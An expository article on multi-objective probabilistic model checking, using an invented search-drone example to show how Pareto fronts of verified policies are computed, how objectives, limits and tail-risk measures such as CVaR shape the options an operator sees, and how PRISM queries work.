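# Human Choice Among Pareto-Optimal Verified Policies

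## What the operator chooses between

Probabilistic model checking is a method for calculating how a system that involves chance will behave. An engineer writes a model of the system, and software uses it to compute the probability of an event, such as a crash, or an average quantity, such as fuel used. The method dates from the 1980s, when computer scientists wanted to establish that randomised algorithms were correct. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) describes how the field has recently moved from checking fixed designs towards generating the rules by which a machine acts. A robot may have to save battery and also finish its mission quickly. When aims conflict like this, there is usually no single best rule. The software can produce a set of rules, with computed figures for each, and a person picks one.

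### Models, policies and objectives

The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of the states a system can be in, the actions available in each state, and the probabilities of what follows each action. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) builds one for a children's board game in which the players try to pick all the fruit from four trees before a raven reaches the orchard. Each state records the fruit left on the trees, the raven's position and the last die roll. Most rolls determine the move, but when the die shows a basket, the players choose which fruit to take. Even this small game has about 22,500 states.

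A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Some papers call it a strategy, a scheduler, an adversary or a controller. A deterministic policy specifies one action for each situation, while a randomised policy may leave the action to chance. Once a policy has fixed every choice, only the chance events remain, and software can compute the probability of each outcome. In the orchard game, the best policy wins with probability 0.63.

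An objective is a quantity that someone wants to make large or small, such as the probability of winning the game or of picking all the cherries before the raven arrives. Which policy is best depends on the objective. The policy that Volk and colleagues computed for winning collects all the cherries with probability 0.77, whereas a policy built for collecting cherries does so with probability 0.91.

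A verified policy is one whose figures on stated objectives someone has computed or proved relative to a stated model. What an engineer gets back depends on the question. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker (2012), in *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking*, distinguish three questions about several objectives at once:

- Does any policy meet a given list of thresholds?
- How good can one objective get while the others stay within their thresholds?
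- Which combinations of values are achievable such that improving one would worsen another?

Only the last of these gives a person several options to choose from. An engineer who asks for the highest chance of delivering a message using less than 100 millijoules gets a single best value, because she has already settled the trade-off by setting the energy limit.

### Three policies for a search drone

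*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) models a remotely controlled drone watching a road network as a Markov decision process. The best route depends on the mission's objective, such as using little fuel. The model also includes the human operator's workload and fatigue.

In a smaller, invented case, a drone has to search a valley for a missing hiker. The designer, who builds the model, has computed three deterministic policies, each with a fixed mission time and a probability of losing the drone. The operator picks one of them. The hiker is a stakeholder, meaning someone the choice affects.

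| Policy | Mission time | Probability of losing the drone |
|---|---|---|
| P | 10 minutes | 8% |
| Q | 15 minutes | 5% |
| R | 20 minutes | 1% |

One policy dominates another when it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. If every objective is to be minimized, a policy with values x dominates a policy with values y when xᵢ ≤ yᵢ for every objective i and xⱼ < yⱼ for some objective j. None of the three drone policies dominates another, because in each pair the faster policy is riskier. A fourth policy that took 16 minutes and lost the drone 6% of the time would be excluded, because Q is both faster and less risky.

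A policy is Pareto-optimal when no available policy dominates it. The Pareto front is the set of objective values that these policies reach, here the three pairs (10, 8%), (15, 5%) and (20, 1%).

The trade-off rate between two policies is how much of one objective the operator gives up for one unit of the other. Moving from P to Q adds 5 minutes of flying and removes 3 percentage points of risk, or 0.6 points per minute. Moving from Q to R adds another 5 minutes and removes 4 points, or 0.8 per minute. The rate for moving directly from P to R is 0.7. In a thousand missions, P would lose about 80 drones, Q about 50 and R about 10. The step from P to Q adds about 167 minutes of flying for each drone saved, and the step from Q to R adds 125.

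This has an odd consequence for Q. Suppose the operator would always give up the same number of minutes, v, to save one drone. The total cost of each policy in minutes is then:

- P: 10 + 0.08v
- Q: 15 + 0.05v
- R: 20 + 0.01v

Q has a lower total than P only when v is above 167, and a lower total than R only when v is below 125. No value of v meets both conditions, so an operator with a constant rate will never pick Q. They will pick P if a drone is worth less than about 143 minutes and R if it is worth more.

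If only averages count, tossing a coin between P and R also dominates Q, because it averages 15 minutes with a 4.5% chance of losing the drone. But a middle option can be better than a coin toss between the extremes. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) gives an example with two targets to reach. One action reaches the first target with probability 0.6 and never the second, another reaches the second with probability 0.8 and never the first, and a compromise action reaches each with probability 0.5. Tossing a coin between the two extreme actions reaches the targets with probabilities of only 0.3 and 0.4, so the compromise is better for both.

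Averages may be the wrong measure, though. Under the coin toss, no single mission takes 15 minutes, since half take 10 and half take 20. If only 16 minutes of daylight remain, R finishes too late, and Q is the safest policy that finishes in time. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) raise a similar objection about medicine in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, where they note that patients would probably not accept a treatment drawn at random. The designer settles whether Q stays on the front before the operator sees anything. Q stays if only the three deterministic policies are available, but drops out if mixtures are also available and policies are compared by their averages.

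### Before, during or after the optimisation

Any two policies can be ranked or tied on a single objective, but with two objectives some pairs, such as P and Q, are neither ranked nor tied. *Optimization on Pareto sets* (2023) states more generally that multiple objectives give no canonical total ordering of the solutions. The ordering has to come from elsewhere, usually from a person. *Towards Fairness-Aware Multi-Objective Optimization* (2022) classifies methods by whether that person takes part before, during or after the optimisation.

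A person who states a preference beforehand usually supplies a weight vector, a list of non-negative numbers that add up to one and give each objective's importance in a weighted sum. The software returns only the policy with the best sum. In the drone example, v likewise sets the importance of risk relative to time. At 60 minutes per drone, the totals are 14.8 for P, 18 for Q and 20.6 for R, so the drone flies P, which has the lowest total. At 200 minutes, they are 26, 25 and 22, so it flies R. The person could instead ask for the fastest policy with a risk of at most, say, 5%. That selects Q, which no weights on these two objectives would select. The outcome can therefore depend on the form in which someone states a preference, as well as on how much they care about losing a drone.

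Weights are convenient when they are known. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, imagine a public transport system that has to limit both delays and pollution, where pollution credits have a market price that changes daily. Planners can compute a set of policies once and use each day's price to pick one. This selection requires no human judgement, even though it happens after the optimisation. But suppose that a faster service needs a new railway line that would spoil a beautiful view. Planners could try to price the view, perhaps from the fall in nearby house prices. Roijers and colleagues object that this forces people to weigh hypothetical trade-offs, which can be much harder than choosing between actual alternatives. *Demonstrating the Applicability of PAINT to Computationally Expensive Real-life Multiobjective Optimization*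 (2011) similarly notes that people may struggle to define preferences before they have seen a feasible solution.

The person can avoid this by giving preferences during the optimisation. The software shows a candidate, the person reacts, and the search continues from there. The drone's operator might see Q, reply that 5% is too much and that a few more minutes would be acceptable, and then see R. These methods treat the person's answers as partial and possibly mistaken, so the person is not bound by the first one.

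The remaining possibility is to compute the front first and let the person pick from it. Chen, Boggess and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis with Uncertain Human Preferences*, illustrate such a front with a rescue robot that must reach a victim by a short route while passing few fire zones. Three routes on the map give three Pareto-optimal points, which a person can compare directly. Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues (2023), in *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?*, give a psychological reason for waiting until then to ask for preferences. Research suggests that people often form preferences at the moment of choice, in response to the context, so there may be no settled weights to ask for in advance.

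Picking afterwards is hard when there are many options. Three policies fit in a small table, but Osika and colleagues estimate that a problem with five objectives has on the order of hundreds of solutions. *A revision on Multi-Criteria Decision Making methods for Multi-UAV Mission Planning Support* (2024) describes mission planning for several drones with seven conflicting objectives, where operators need software to help them select a plan. The software ranks the plans by the importance the operator gives each criterion, which reintroduces weights after the optimisation. Picking from the front is attractive when there are two or three objectives and a handful of policies. With more, the operator will in practice see only a selection made by a person or a program.

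### What the proof settles

If the designer's model is right, verification establishes figures such as R's 1% rate of losing the drone per mission, and the operator doesn't need to trust anyone's intuition about them.

The condition matters a good deal. Volk and colleagues recomputed the orchard game after replacing the exact probability of 1/6 for each face of the die with a range from 5/36 to 7/36. The best achievable chance of winning, which had been 0.63, then ranged from 0.43 with the probabilities least favorable to the players to 0.80 with the most favorable. This small change to the die mattered much more than how the players played. Software settings also affect the result. When the researchers loosened the required numerical precision from one in a million to 0.1, the computed chance of winning fell to 0.58, even though the game was unchanged.

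The drone's figures depend on similar inputs, such as how often a gust exceeds what the motors can handle. Suppose the designer has underestimated the wind late in the flight, and R actually loses the drone 6% of the time. Then Q is both faster and safer than R, and R should not have been among the operator's options, even though the calculation was correct.

Even with a perfect model, no proof shows that R is better than P. That depends on how much a drone matters compared with ten minutes of a hiker's time in the cold, which the MDP does not specify. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, a robot smashes a vase because swerving would have raised the chance of running into the family dog by 0.5%. The owner might think the robot overestimated the danger to the dog, which is a dispute about a figure. Or the owner might accept the figure but think the vase was worth that small risk, which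 is a dispute about values. Separate figures for each objective let the owner see which dispute it is, whereas a single combined score would show only that swerving rated lower.

### A check or a signature

There are two ways to understand what the operator does when picking from a front of verified policies.

The choice can be seen as a check on the system, and Hayes and colleagues argue for something close to this. An engineer who fixes the weights in advance is guessing at the preferences of the people who ought to decide, such as a government in the case of a reservoir, and the guess puts decision power "where it does not belong". Offering those people a menu of policies gives the power back to them. It can also reveal mistakes in how the problem was defined. In one of the paper's examples, planners inspecting an optimiser's traffic policies notice high pollution around a school. They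 then go beyond choosing and correct the designer's work, splitting the pollution objective in two, with a separate measure for sensitive places, and computing the options again.

On the other reading, the operator merely approves decisions that other people made earlier. By the time the operator sees P, Q and R, the designer has decided to count mission time and the loss of the drone but not the chance of finding the hiker, has supplied the wind data, and has ruled out the coin toss that would have removed Q. The operator's preference between ten minutes and seven percentage points may be sincere, but it does not change those decisions, and the record afterwards shows that a human approved the policy.

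Each reading can be true of some systems, and a menu of three verified policies looks the same either way. Which reading applies depends on whether the operator can recognise a figure that must be wrong, ask for a missing objective, or refuse the whole menu. Researchers can test for these abilities. An operator who has none of them still expresses a preference, but cannot catch a designer's error.

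## Choosing the objectives, the limits and the measure of risk

The designer influences which policies are offered by deciding which harms to count, how to measure them, whose harms to add together, and whether to trade safety against other objectives or treat it as a limit. Verification cannot catch a mistake in these decisions, because the software only computes the quantities the designer has defined.

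### Which harms count and how to measure them

It helps to keep the list of objectives short, because each extra objective makes the computation longer and usually puts more policies on the front. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Alignment of AI Systems' Risk Attitudes, and Four Real-Life Examples*, reduces the list to one objective by measuring every outcome in a single unit, such as dollars. Software can then give a clear recommendation by finding the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of how much the decision-maker values each possible outcome. But someone has to put a dollar value on an injury before anyone sees the options, and Osika and colleagues note that adding or dropping an objective later means reworking the combined formula.

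The designer then chooses a number to represent each harm. In an example from Osika and colleagues, a designer who wants to limit pollution might use the density of fine particles in the air or an air quality index. Such a number is a proxy measure: the model can compute it, and the designer hopes that it rises and falls with the harm.

Suppose the drone's designer is worried about people living under the route. A census map shows that P flies over 400 residents and R over 350. That count is a reasonable proxy for harm from noise, but for harm from a drone falling on someone, it leaves out how likely the drone is to fall. Multiplying each count by the probability of losing the drone gives 32 for P and 3.5 for R, so P is about nine times worse, though the plain counts are similar. The adjusted figure is also rough, since some drones will come down in empty fields.

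The designer could instead estimate injuries directly. That is closer to what residents care about, but it requires guesses about where the drone would fall and who would be outdoors, which an operator would struggle to check. A head count is easier to check because anyone can compare it with a map. However, an optimiser can improve a simple proxy like this without reducing the harm. If the count covers only registered residents, the software will send the drone over a school or a campsite as if it were empty ground.

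Adding people's harms together is a further decision. Suppose that P's 400 residents all live in one village and R's 350 in another. A single total makes R look better, but separate counts show that each policy spares one village and burdens the other. The total treats every resident equally and leaves one fewer objective to compare, but it lets a benefit to one village cancel a harm to the other, which neither village has agreed to. The same problem arises on a larger scale in a case that Osika and colleagues describe, where planners must set water releases from four reservoirs on the Nile over 20 years. The objectives include water shortages in Egypt and Sudan and hydropower in Egypt and Ethiopia. If the planners used one total for shortages, a smaller shortage in Egypt would offset a larger one in Sudan.

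### What an omitted objective removes

Another policy in the drone example, S, takes 12 minutes and loses the drone 9% of the time, but it goes around the houses and flies over no residents. P is faster and less risky, so it dominates S on those two objectives. Software that compares only time and risk therefore discards S, and the operator never learns that it existed.

| Policy | Mission time | Probability of losing the drone | Residents overflown |
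|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 minutes | 8% | 400 |
| R | 20 minutes | 1% | 350 |
| S | 12 minutes | 9% | 0 |

Once overflight counts as an objective, P no longer dominates S. Neither R nor Q dominates S, because both take longer. S is therefore Pareto-optimal, although its flight time and risk have not changed.

Chang, Brill and Hopkins (1981) argue in *Methods for Generating Alternative Solutions to Water Resources Planning Problems* that a public planning model usually lacks at least one objective that matters, so the best plan may well be one that the model classes as inferior.

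Leaving out an objective shortens the menu, but it rarely adds a policy that doesn't belong there. If no policy dominates P on time and risk, none will dominate it when overflight is added, unless another policy ties with P exactly on both. P, Q and R therefore keep their places, and all their figures are correct, so checking the figures would not reveal the missing objective. An operator would need other information to notice it, such as a map showing that P and R both cross houses.

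### Searching among the dominated policies

A missing objective can be added to the model only once somebody has thought of it. *Modeling to Generate Alternatives* (Brill, Chang and Hopkins, 1982) proposed a method for handling issues that are left out of a model because they are hard to quantify, or because nobody knows of them or has mentioned them. A planning problem often has many solutions with nearly the same scores but very different decisions, and some of these may be much better on the missing issues. The software should therefore produce a few plans that score well and differ sharply from one another. On a land-use model from a regional planning commission, the method found plans that met the targets for the modelled objectives but had drastically different patterns of land use.

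The method's name is Hop, Skip and Jump. Chang and colleagues describe how it works for a planner who wants to minimise cost:

1. Find the cheapest plan.
2. Decide how much more a plan may cost, for example 10% above the minimum.
3. List everything that the cheapest plan uses, and search within the cost allowance for a plan that uses as little of it as possible.
4. Add the new plan's components to the list and repeat until no new plan appears.

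With several objectives, the planner sets an allowance for each. The drone's designer could start from P and look for a route that shares as few map squares with it as possible. With an allowance of 20%, a route may take up to 12 minutes and lose the drone up to 9.6% of the time, so S just qualifies. With an allowance of 10%, the limits are 11 minutes and 8.8%, and S fails both. The designer has to set the allowance without knowing which routes it will rule out.

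Chang and colleagues tested several such methods on a wastewater system, where the planner chooses the sites and sizes of treatment plants and the pipes between them. Hop, Skip and Jump produced only three or four alternatives from one starting plan. Tighter cost targets could yield more plans, but these were more alike. Hop, Skip and Jump tended to vary how centralised the system was, while a method that picked components at random tended to keep a similar number of plants and change their locations. None of the methods could guarantee the most different set of plans, partly because there is no perfect definition of "different". For example, two drone routes one street apart may share no map squares but still disturb the same neighbourhood.

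*G-ORACLE* (2026) reports that energy planners now use this approach widely. In one study it reviews, Sasse and Trutnevyte found that near-optimal systems involved trade-offs between low cost and fairness to different regions. A planner who saw only the cheapest system would have missed these trade-offs.

*ORACLE* (2025) notes that most earlier methods rely on rules of thumb and rarely guarantee that they cover the near-optimal range or sample it without bias. Its own method approximates the whole range if the model is convex, meaning that any mixture of two permitted solutions is also permitted. An MDP can meet this condition if the designer allows randomised policies and compares averages, but it generally does not if only deterministic policies are available.

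Mapping every near-optimal design can produce more options than anyone can inspect. *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways* (2025) maps all the designs within 10% of the lowest cost for importing fuels made with electricity, and can then generate large numbers of alternatives within seconds, so someone has to select again. That selection may still not contain what stakeholders want. *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026) points out that energy models describe technical configurations, while stakeholders judge a plan on broader objectives that the model may not contain. It therefore combines the search with multi-criteria decision analysis, which scores the options on stakeholders' objectives, including qualitative ones.

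A generated alternative also comes with no stated reason to choose it. On time and risk, S looks slightly worse than P, but so would a route with no advantages at all. S helps if the operator looks at it on a map and realises that it avoids the houses. Chang and colleagues suggest that planners who discover an overlooked issue this way add it to the model, if they can quantify it, and run the search again. Its figures would then put S on the front, and the operator would no longer have to spot its advantage.

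### Safety as an objective or as a limit

A designer who includes overflight can make it an objective, which leaves the operator free to choose P, R or S. The designer can instead make it a limit, such as a rule against flying over houses, which would leave only S in the table above.

The usual formal model for limits is the constrained MDP. *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (2025) describes it as a problem in which the software maximises a reward while keeping each cost within its threshold.

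Limits are useful when the person choosing isn't the person at risk. The residents gain little if the drone finds the hiker sooner, and an operator under time pressure might accept more risk to them for a faster search. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* considers a similar problem with AI agents that act for a user with little supervision. The user may be happy to take large risks, but those risks also affect developers and the rest of society, who may want guardrails on the attitudes to risk that an agent can adopt. A limit on the menu is one such guardrail, and the operator can follow their own preferences within it.

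But a limit is crude because it excludes policies regardless of their other merits. If the designer caps the probability of losing the drone at 5%, the operator can't choose P even when the hiker is bleeding and five minutes could save a life. A cap of 8% would exclude S, although S is the only one of the three policies that avoids the houses. A limit also doesn't favor policies that do better than required. When someone asks for the fastest policy with at most an 8% loss rate, the software returns P without showing that ten more minutes would cut the rate to 1%. A limit can also be too strict for any policy to meet, as a 0.5% cap would be in this example.

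The designer can recover much of what a limit hides by varying it. Caps of 8%, 5% and 1% give P, Q and R respectively, which make up the whole original front. The main difference between a limit and an objective is therefore whether the designer or the operator chooses the number.

Designers can also combine the two by setting a cap on risk that the operator cannot change and treating risk below the cap as an objective. This works well when residents or a regulator have agreed on a maximum risk and the operator knows how urgent the mission is. It works less well if the designer invented the cap, because the operator cannot tell from the menu which policies the cap removed.

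### Averages and tails

Whether safety is an objective or a limit, the designer has to summarise it as a number. For an event that either happens or doesn't, such as losing the drone, the probability is enough. Harms that vary in size are harder to summarise.

Suppose a drone can follow one of two routes. On the woodland route it hits a branch in one run in 10, causing 1 unit of damage. On the motorway route it falls into traffic in one run in 1,000, causing 100 units. Both routes average 0.1 units of damage per run, so an operator who saw only the average would think them equally safe.

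Tail risk is how bad the worst small share of outcomes is. One way to measure it is the value-at-risk, which is a percentile of the losses. For a loss X and a share t of the worst runs, it is the smallest value v such that X exceeds v with probability at most t. Another is the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which is the mean loss over that worst share. Meggendorfer (2022), in *Risk-aware Stochastic Shortest Path*, gives a formula that also works when losses come in steps:

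CVaRₜ(X) = (1/t) × [P(X > v) × E(X | X > v) + (t − P(X > v)) × v]

The first term covers the runs with losses above v. The second fills the rest of the share t with runs that lose exactly v. For the worst 1% of runs on the motorway route, v is 0 because 99.9% of runs cause no damage. The worst 1% then consists of 0.1% of runs that lose 100 and 0.9% that lose nothing, so the mean loss is (0.001 × 100) / 0.01 = 10.

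| Measure of loss | Woodland route | Motorway route |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Value-at-risk, worst 1% | 1 | 0 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 1 | 1 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 1 | 10 |
| CVaR, worst 0.1% | 1 | 100 |

The motorway route looks safer on value-at-risk, and would still look safer if the accident caused a loss of a million units, because a percentile doesn't change when the losses beyond it grow. Meggendorfer constructs an MDP with the same problem, in which one action is better on average and on value-at-risk, but the other has the lower mean over the worst 15% of runs. Optimising the percentile improves the best 85% of runs regardless of how bad the rest become.

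Percentiles are, however, easy for people to state and check. A percentile objective requires a quantity to meet a given threshold with at least a given probability. *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014) considers requirements such as arriving within a given time in 95% of cases and keeping fuel use below a threshold in half of cases. Because these two requirements apply separately, together they guarantee only that at least 45% of trips are both punctual and economical.

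A very cautious designer could plan for the worst possible run. In *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2018) consider this unreasonably pessimistic in most probabilistic models, because it can mean planning for events of probability zero, such as a fair coin that never lands heads. CVaR equals the average when t is 100% and approaches the worst case as t shrinks towards zero.

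CVaR also gives some protection against errors in the model's probabilities. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) showed that CVaR equals the average loss under the worst modelling errors within a fixed limit. For the worst 1%, the limit is that any run can be up to 100 times more likely than in the model. The chance of an accident on the motorway route could then be one in 10, and the average loss would be 10, the same as the CVaR.

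If the designer reports only averages, tail risk becomes another omitted objective. For example, a river route that loses 1.1 units in one run in 10 has an average loss of 0.11. The motorway route has a lower average loss, so it dominates if the two take equally long. But the mean loss over the worst 1% of runs is 10 for the motorway route and only 1.1 for the river route. Limits can miss tail risk too. *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* notes that the usual constrained MDP caps expected costs, which guarantees nothing about the tail. The paper caps the CVaR of each cost instead.

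The mathematics doesn't determine how large the worst share should be. The two routes are equal at 10% and differ by a factor of 100 at 0.1%. Paté-Cornell argues that there is no "right" attitude to risk, and that people may not notice the one that an analyst has built into a system. She describes a patient who had a negative biopsy after a slightly unclear mammogram. An AI system recommended a further, surgical test. The patient declined, because she knew her own medical history and was less averse to the remote risk of cancer than the recommendation implied. She was still free of cancer 25 years later, which doesn't prove her right, since a foolish gamble can succeed. But the case shows that a recommendation can mix facts with someone else's caution. A menu that reports "tail risk" should therefore state which share of runs it covers, and preferably give figures for more than one share.

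### What software can compute

Tail measures are harder to optimise than averages. Software usually plans backwards from the end of a task, one step at a time. This works for averages because the average cost from one state is the weighted mean of the average costs from the states that may follow. Tail measures don't combine as simply, because all the bad runs may pass through the same next state.

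Meggendorfer nevertheless gives two exact methods for the total cost of reaching a goal. In the simplest version, every step costs 1. If the value-at-risk is n steps, the CVaR is n + E/t, where E is the average number of steps still to go after step n, counting finished runs as zero. For n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, the software finds the policy with the lowest E among those that finish often enough by step n. It can stop when n exceeds the best CVaR found so far.

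In the worst case, the running time grows exponentially with the size of the model, but some realistic models are much easier. A model of a FireWire communication protocol with 138,130 states took three seconds, the same as optimising its average. A smaller model, of a robot trying to reach its charger without getting close to a janitor, took 221 seconds at its largest size, compared with 15 seconds for the average. These times are for the faster of the two methods, which can also handle several values of t in one run with almost no extra computation. The slower method, linear programming, ran out of memory on the FireWire model, but it is the one that Meggendorfer says can be adapted to find the best average for a given limit on CVaR, which a designer needs for a menu that trades the average against tail risk.

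Křetínský and Meggendorfer studied MDPs in which the payoff depends on which target the system reaches, or on its long-run average reward. Software can optimise the CVaR of one such payoff in polynomial time, so large models are usually manageable. The problem is NP-hard with several payoffs, so no known method is fast in every case. A designer who wants separate tail figures for the drone, the hiker and the residents may therefore have to accept a small model or an approximation.

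An operator also can't work out the tail risk of a mixture of policies by averaging the figures on the menu. A coin toss between the woodland and motorway routes still averages 0.1 units, but the mean over its worst 1% of runs is 5.95, which is higher than 5.5, the average of the two routes' figures of 1 and 10.

Percentile objectives are easier in some respects. For most of the payoffs that Randour and colleagues studied, computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the model if the number of requirements is fixed, but it can grow exponentially with that number. No algorithm can answer every case when the requirements concern several running totals that can both rise and fall, such as a battery's charge.

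Published methods for tail risk have also contained errors. Chow and colleagues proposed planning backwards for CVaR by adding to each state the share of runs from there that count as bad. Other researchers adopted the approach, and some applied it to motion planning for automated vehicles. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, then found a small counterexample showing that the method can return a policy that isn't the best, however finely the software divides the possible shares. The method effectively lets the choice of action depend on how the bad runs are spread across the states, but a real policy has to commit to an action before that is known.

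Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, showed that the method's figures can make a policy look safer than it is. They also found an MDP in which no single policy of this type is optimal for every starting level of risk, and they recommend computing a separate policy for each level that someone might want. A designer who planned to get cautious, moderate and bold options from one run of this method would instead have to compute each one separately.

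These errors concern the search for the best policy, and they do not affect methods that track the total cost so far. Hau and colleagues prove that the step-by-step calculation is correct for a policy that is already fixed. A designer can therefore calculate the CVaR of every policy on the menu correctly and still miss a better one, so the verified policies may not be Pareto-optimal.

An operator who chooses a route by its worst 1% of runs may find, halfway through the flight, that the same measure now favours a different route, even if the original choice was optimal. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) explains that, among measures that satisfy the standard axioms for risk and depend only on the probabilities of the outcomes, only the average and the worst case avoid this problem under fairly general assumptions. The designer can restore consistent planning by applying a tail measure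 afresh at each step. But two policies with the same distribution of total losses may then receive different scores, which would be hard to explain to an operator.

### Pareto-optimal and still bad

Even if the designer has included every relevant objective and the software has found the whole front, the policies on it may still be terrible. The economist Amartya Sen made this point about societies in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). If some people live in luxury while others starve, and the only way to feed the hungry is to take something from the rich, the situation is Pareto-optimal because nobody can gain without someone else losing.

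The same is true of a menu of policies. A drone policy that took 9 minutes and lost the drone 60% of the time would be on the front, because no other policy in the example is as fast. If the designer counts each village's overflights as a separate objective, a policy that sends every flight over one village can also be Pareto-optimal, as long as any relief for that village would burden the other. Adding an omitted objective tends to admit more bad policies along with the good ones, since a policy can stay on the front by being better than its rivals in just one respect. A limit, such as a maximum loss rate of 10%, can remove some of the bad ones.

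Comparing policies also doesn't show whether any of them is acceptable. In a storm, every available flight might lose the drone at least 40% of the time, and some of those flights would still be Pareto-optimal. An operator who has to pick one might launch the least bad. Leaving the drone on the ground has no risk of losing it, so no flight can dominate that option, but the operator won't see it if the designer has modelled only flights. The designer could add it with figures such as the 90 minutes a rescue team would need to search the valley on foot, so that the operator could compare flying with not flying.

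## Computing the trade-offs and certifying each policy

Once the designer has settled the objectives, software has to find the policies worth offering. Listing every policy works for three drone routes, but a model with 200 states and two actions in each has about 10⁶⁰ deterministic policies, so the software has to find the Pareto front without checking them one by one. The method it uses determines which policies the operator can see and what has been proved about them.

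### Three queries in PRISM

PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker, accepts the three kinds of question that Forejt and colleagues distinguished, which it calls achievability, numerical and Pareto queries. Each query starts with the word `multi`, following the syntax in PRISM's *Multi-objective Properties*.

An achievability query asks whether any policy meets a list of thresholds. For the search drone, an engineer could ask for an average time of at most 15 minutes and a probability of loss of at most 5%:

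```
multi(R{"time"}<=15 [ C ], P<=0.05 [ F "lost" ])
```

`R` stands for an expected total, and `C` means that the total accumulates over the whole run. `P` stands for a probability, and `F "lost"` means eventually reaching a state that the designer labelled "lost". The answer is yes, because Q qualifies.

A numerical query replaces one threshold with a question mark. This one asks for the lowest average time among policies that keep the risk within 5%:

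```
multi(R{"time"}min=? [ C ], P<=0.05 [ F "lost" ])
```

A Pareto query leaves both objectives open, and PRISM returns an approximation of the front:

```
multi(R{"time"}min=? [ C ], Pmin=? [ F "lost" ])
```

An ordinary property such as `P<0.01 [ F "error" ]` is true only if every policy satisfies it, whereas a `multi` query is true if at least one policy satisfies all its conditions. A true result therefore means that a safe policy exists, and the drone is safe only if it follows one.

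An engineer can't tell from a negative answer how far the request was from being achievable. *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026) mentions a method by Robinson and Su that finds the achievable point nearest to the requested one, which the engineer can use as a basis for negotiation.

Of the three deterministic policies, Q is the fastest with a risk of at most 5%, and it takes 15 minutes. For the numerical query above, PRISM would report about 14.3 minutes, because it also considers randomised policies.

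### Linear programming

Linear programming finds the best value of a weighted sum of unknowns, subject to inequalities that are also weighted sums. In the drone example, the unknowns are the probabilities p, q and r of flying each route. The numerical query becomes:

- minimise 10p + 15q + 20r
- subject to 8p + 5q + r ≤ 5
- with p + q + r = 1 and no negative values

The solution is p = 4/7, q = 0 and r = 3/7, which gives an average of 14.3 minutes and a 5% risk.

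A full MDP has choices in many states, so the unknowns are the expected number of times the policy takes each action in each state. The constraints require the drone to leave each state as often as it enters it, except where it starts and stops. Software can then compute a policy from a solution by choosing actions in each state in proportion to their expected number of uses.

Etessami and colleagues used this approach to prove that software can answer an achievability query in time polynomial in the size of the MDP, and can produce a suitable policy when one exists. But if the requirements are written in temporal logic, the time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formulas. That is no worse than for a single objective, and the formulas are usually far shorter than the model.

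The resulting policies may need both randomisation and memory. If the objectives are only the probabilities of reaching targets, the policy can choose each action based only on the current state, with some randomness. Other requirements depend on what has already happened. For example, a drone that has to inspect both ends of a valley, in either order, must remember at the halfway point which end it has already seen.

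Computing the whole front is harder than answering one query. Etessami and colleagues constructed MDPs with only two objectives in which the number of corners on the front grows faster than any polynomial in the number of states. They therefore also considered approximate fronts. An approximate front with tolerance ε lists enough sets of values that, for every achievable set, some listed set is at least as good once each of its values is multiplied by 1 + ε. Software can compute such a front in time polynomial in the size of the model and in 1/ε.

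A small tolerance can matter a lot for safety. Suppose the objective is the probability of bringing the drone home and ε is 0.1. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time can then replace one that succeeds 99% of the time, because 1.1 × 0.90 = 0.99, even though it loses ten times as many drones.

### Closing in on the front

Forejt and colleagues replaced the single linear program with a series of simpler problems, each with one objective:

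1. Choose a weight vector.
2. Find a policy with the best weighted sum, and compute its value on each objective.
3. Record these values as an achievable point, and rule out every combination with a better weighted sum.
4. Find the largest gap between the recorded points and the excluded region, choose weights that test it, and repeat until the gap is smaller than a set tolerance.

The recorded points, their mixtures and any points worse than these form an inner bound. The edge of the excluded region is an outer bound, and the true front lies between the two bounds.

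Step 2 uses value iteration. The software starts by giving every state a value of zero. It then recalculates each state's value from its best action, adding the action's weighted cost to the average value of the states that may follow. It repeats this until no value changes by more than a small threshold, then calculates the value of each objective separately for the policy it has found. For objectives with a time limit, which are impractical to handle with linear programming, it works backwards from the last step.

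In the drone example, the software could start by putting all the weight on time. It finds P, with values (10, 8), and rules out anything faster than 10 minutes. It then puts all the weight on risk, finds R, with values (20, 1), and rules out any risk below 1%. So far, a policy that takes 10 minutes with a 1% risk might still exist.

To test this gap, the software chooses weights that make P and R tie, which are 7/17 for a minute and 10/17 for a percentage point. Multiplying everything by 17 gives these sums:

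- P: 7 × 10 + 10 × 8 = 150
- Q: 7 × 15 + 10 × 5 = 155
- R: 7 × 20 + 10 × 1 = 150

The lowest sum is 150, so no policy lies below the straight line from P to R. Mixtures of P and R reach every point on that line, so the two bounds now meet and the search ends. The search never returns Q because Q lies above the line.

The earlier example with two targets takes more rounds. The two extreme actions reach the targets with probabilities (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.8). With weights of 4/7 and 3/7, both score about 0.34. The compromise action, with values (0.5, 0.5), scores 0.5 with those weights, so the software records a new point. It then tests the gap on either side of this point, finds nothing better, and stops after five rounds.

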